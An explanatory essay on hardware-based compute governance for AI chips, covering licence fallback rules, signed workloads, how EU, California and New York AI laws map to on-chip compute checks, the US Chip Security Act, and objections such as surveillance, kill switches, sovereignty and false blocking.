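When its rules or licence expire, a chip could return to a simple, restrictive set of rules that nobody can revoke, rather than stop working. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. The fallback would let the owner keep running small clusters, and possibly any workload the authorities had approved as safe.

The limit on small clusters, S, has to be consistent with the limit on total computation, L. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster at the example's limit of 10^17 FLOP per second would take about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. If S were ten times higher, the same run would take less than ten months, and a developer could use the exemption to avoid L. The restrictions on traffic between clusters, described earlier, are meant to stop someone from combining many exempt clusters.

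Regulators could also choose S based on how much computing power people can already get without secure processors. If anyone can build a 1,000-chip cluster from unmonitored hardware, a stricter limit on monitored chips would inconvenience honest users without stopping determined ones.

Signed workloads could face fewer restrictions because an approver has already examined them. The interim report suggests lifting the limits on cluster size and traffic for these workloads, such as serving a model known to be safe. Approvers could also sign common scientific simulations.

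If approvers signed most of the popular models, most chips that answer users' requests could run under the fallback rules without a licence. Only organisations that develop models or run unusual programs would need one. This would reduce the licensing authority's work and greatly reduce the number of people it could cut off.

A permanent exemption can't be corrected, however. If someone finds a loophole in the fallback rules, the authorities can't force owners to install a fix. If an approved model turns out to be dangerous, a chip under the fallback rules can keep running it. An approval that expires avoids this problem but gives the owner less protection. Governments would also have to decide who can grant permanent approvals, since a state that could sign its own workloads could exempt itself from the treaty.

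Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can become looser but never stricter. The simplest way to do this is to make updates voluntary, since owners will install only those that give them more freedom. The first rules would have to be very strict, perhaps banning every large job except a short list. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments accepting such rules after a major accident. Governments could start with new chips for serving approved models and slowly add permissions for research. But they couldn't add restrictions later, and more efficient algorithms might eventually make jobs below the original limit dangerous.

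### What current laws ask developers to do

Existing AI laws contain a few duties that would be easy to express as tests over receipts. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. The count covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

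The Commission's 2025 guidelines let providers estimate the total from their hardware use or from the size of the model and its training data. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30 per cent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

An interlock's log would count more precisely but might not count what the legal definition covers. It includes unrelated work the chips have done since their last restart, and it leaves out failed attempts to generate training data. A regulator would have to adjust either the log or the definition so that they match.

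California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

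| Legal duty | How far a chip could check it | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission above 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Machine-checkable, if the receipts are complete | Deciding which computation counts |
| Apply the 10^26 threshold, including later changes (California) | Machine-checkable, with a record of the model's ancestry | Deciding which changes are substantial |
| Test the model for systemic risks (EU) | Partly: a receipt can show that a particular test ran | Judging whether the test was good enough |
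| Protect the model from theft (EU) | Partly: logs can show where the weights went | Judging staff, buildings and other software |
| Follow a published safety framework (California) | Partly: some steps leave a record on the chips | Judging promises written in ordinary language |
| Report serious incidents (EU, California, New York) | Mostly a matter of judgement | Finding out what happened and how bad it was |
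| Assess and reduce catastrophic or systemic risk (EU, California) | A matter of judgement | Nearly everything |

Under these laws, the natural automatic response is a report, because even the machine-checkable duties don't require a chip to stop a run. Crossing the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP leads to a notification and extra duties, and the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. A chip that blocked the run at that threshold would impose a ban that the law doesn't contain.

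### The US Chip Security Act

None of these three laws requires a check inside the chip. The closest proposal is the Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop people from smuggling advanced chips to China. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

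The bill's "chip security mechanism" can be separate from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic audits where the buyer uses the chips. The Commerce Department would choose the method and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement on exported chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable inspection. The objection is sound, but random inspections would largely address it.

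A stricter option in the bill has the chip reply to a signal so that others can estimate its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a supporter of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

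In early December 2026 the bill had not yet become law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the bill on chips passes and the Commerce Department chooses location signals, those signals would show roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. They could still give manufacturers a reason to improve the hardware keys that workload checks also need.

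### Objections and the proponents' replies

Critics fear that governments would use the mechanism for surveillance. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues replied that it belongs in data-centre chips, not personal devices, and that owners could compile the firmware from public source code, review every message that leaves the chip and keep the chip off the internet. They also argued that a determined government could already restrict chip sales to licensed cloud companies and order those companies to watch their customers. This last argument is weaker, because governments are more likely to use surveillance when it takes fewer resources, and Petrie and colleagues concede that the mechanism could make it more efficient. The register and inspections added in 2025 further weaken their privacy argument.

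If a chip needs a licence to do any work, that licence is a **kill switch**, whatever its purpose. Several governments could issue licences, with any one sufficient, so that disabling a chip would require all of them to refuse. This protects owners, but it also lets a government friendly to a violator keep the violator's chips running. Fallback rules would protect owners more directly, although Aarne and Petrie expect them to be very hard to build into early versions. A self-destruct mechanism raises the same concern, so Petrie and colleagues would keep it completely separate from the secure processor, leaving no way to trigger it remotely.

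Binding rules also limit national **sovereignty**, since a government could not withdraw its own chips from an agreement if it changed its mind. Proponents say this helps weaker states because it makes a powerful state's promises last. They add that every major state would have a veto, and that a state with chip factories could leave gradually by making chips without the mechanism. These safeguards offer little to countries with neither factories nor a veto. They may not satisfy the major powers either, because one of them could discover a flaw, exploit it and then refuse to sign the update that fixes it.

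Wrongful blocking could be very expensive, since one stopped chip can interrupt a whole training run. Suppose each secure processor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of wrongly blocking its chip. With 10,000 chips, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 1 per cent a day, or about one in six over an 18-day run. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms as a design goal but don't set a maximum rate. The sensible precaution is to block only on exact evidence, such as a FLOP total or a missing signature, and to send statistical evidence to a person.

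The last objection is that AI changes quickly while treaties don't, so the chips might enforce **outdated rules**. Suppose better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After two years, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would permit models as capable as those that once required 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Proponents reply that rules in software are easier to change than a treaty, and that a small majority could adjust a number within an agreed range. But the vetoes that protect countries from abusive changes also delay necessary ones. Aarne and Petrie accept that adding approvers makes the system slower, and they suggest shorter firmware lifetimes if AI starts changing faster. Shorter lifetimes would make operators install new rules promptly, but the approvers would still have to agree on those rules.
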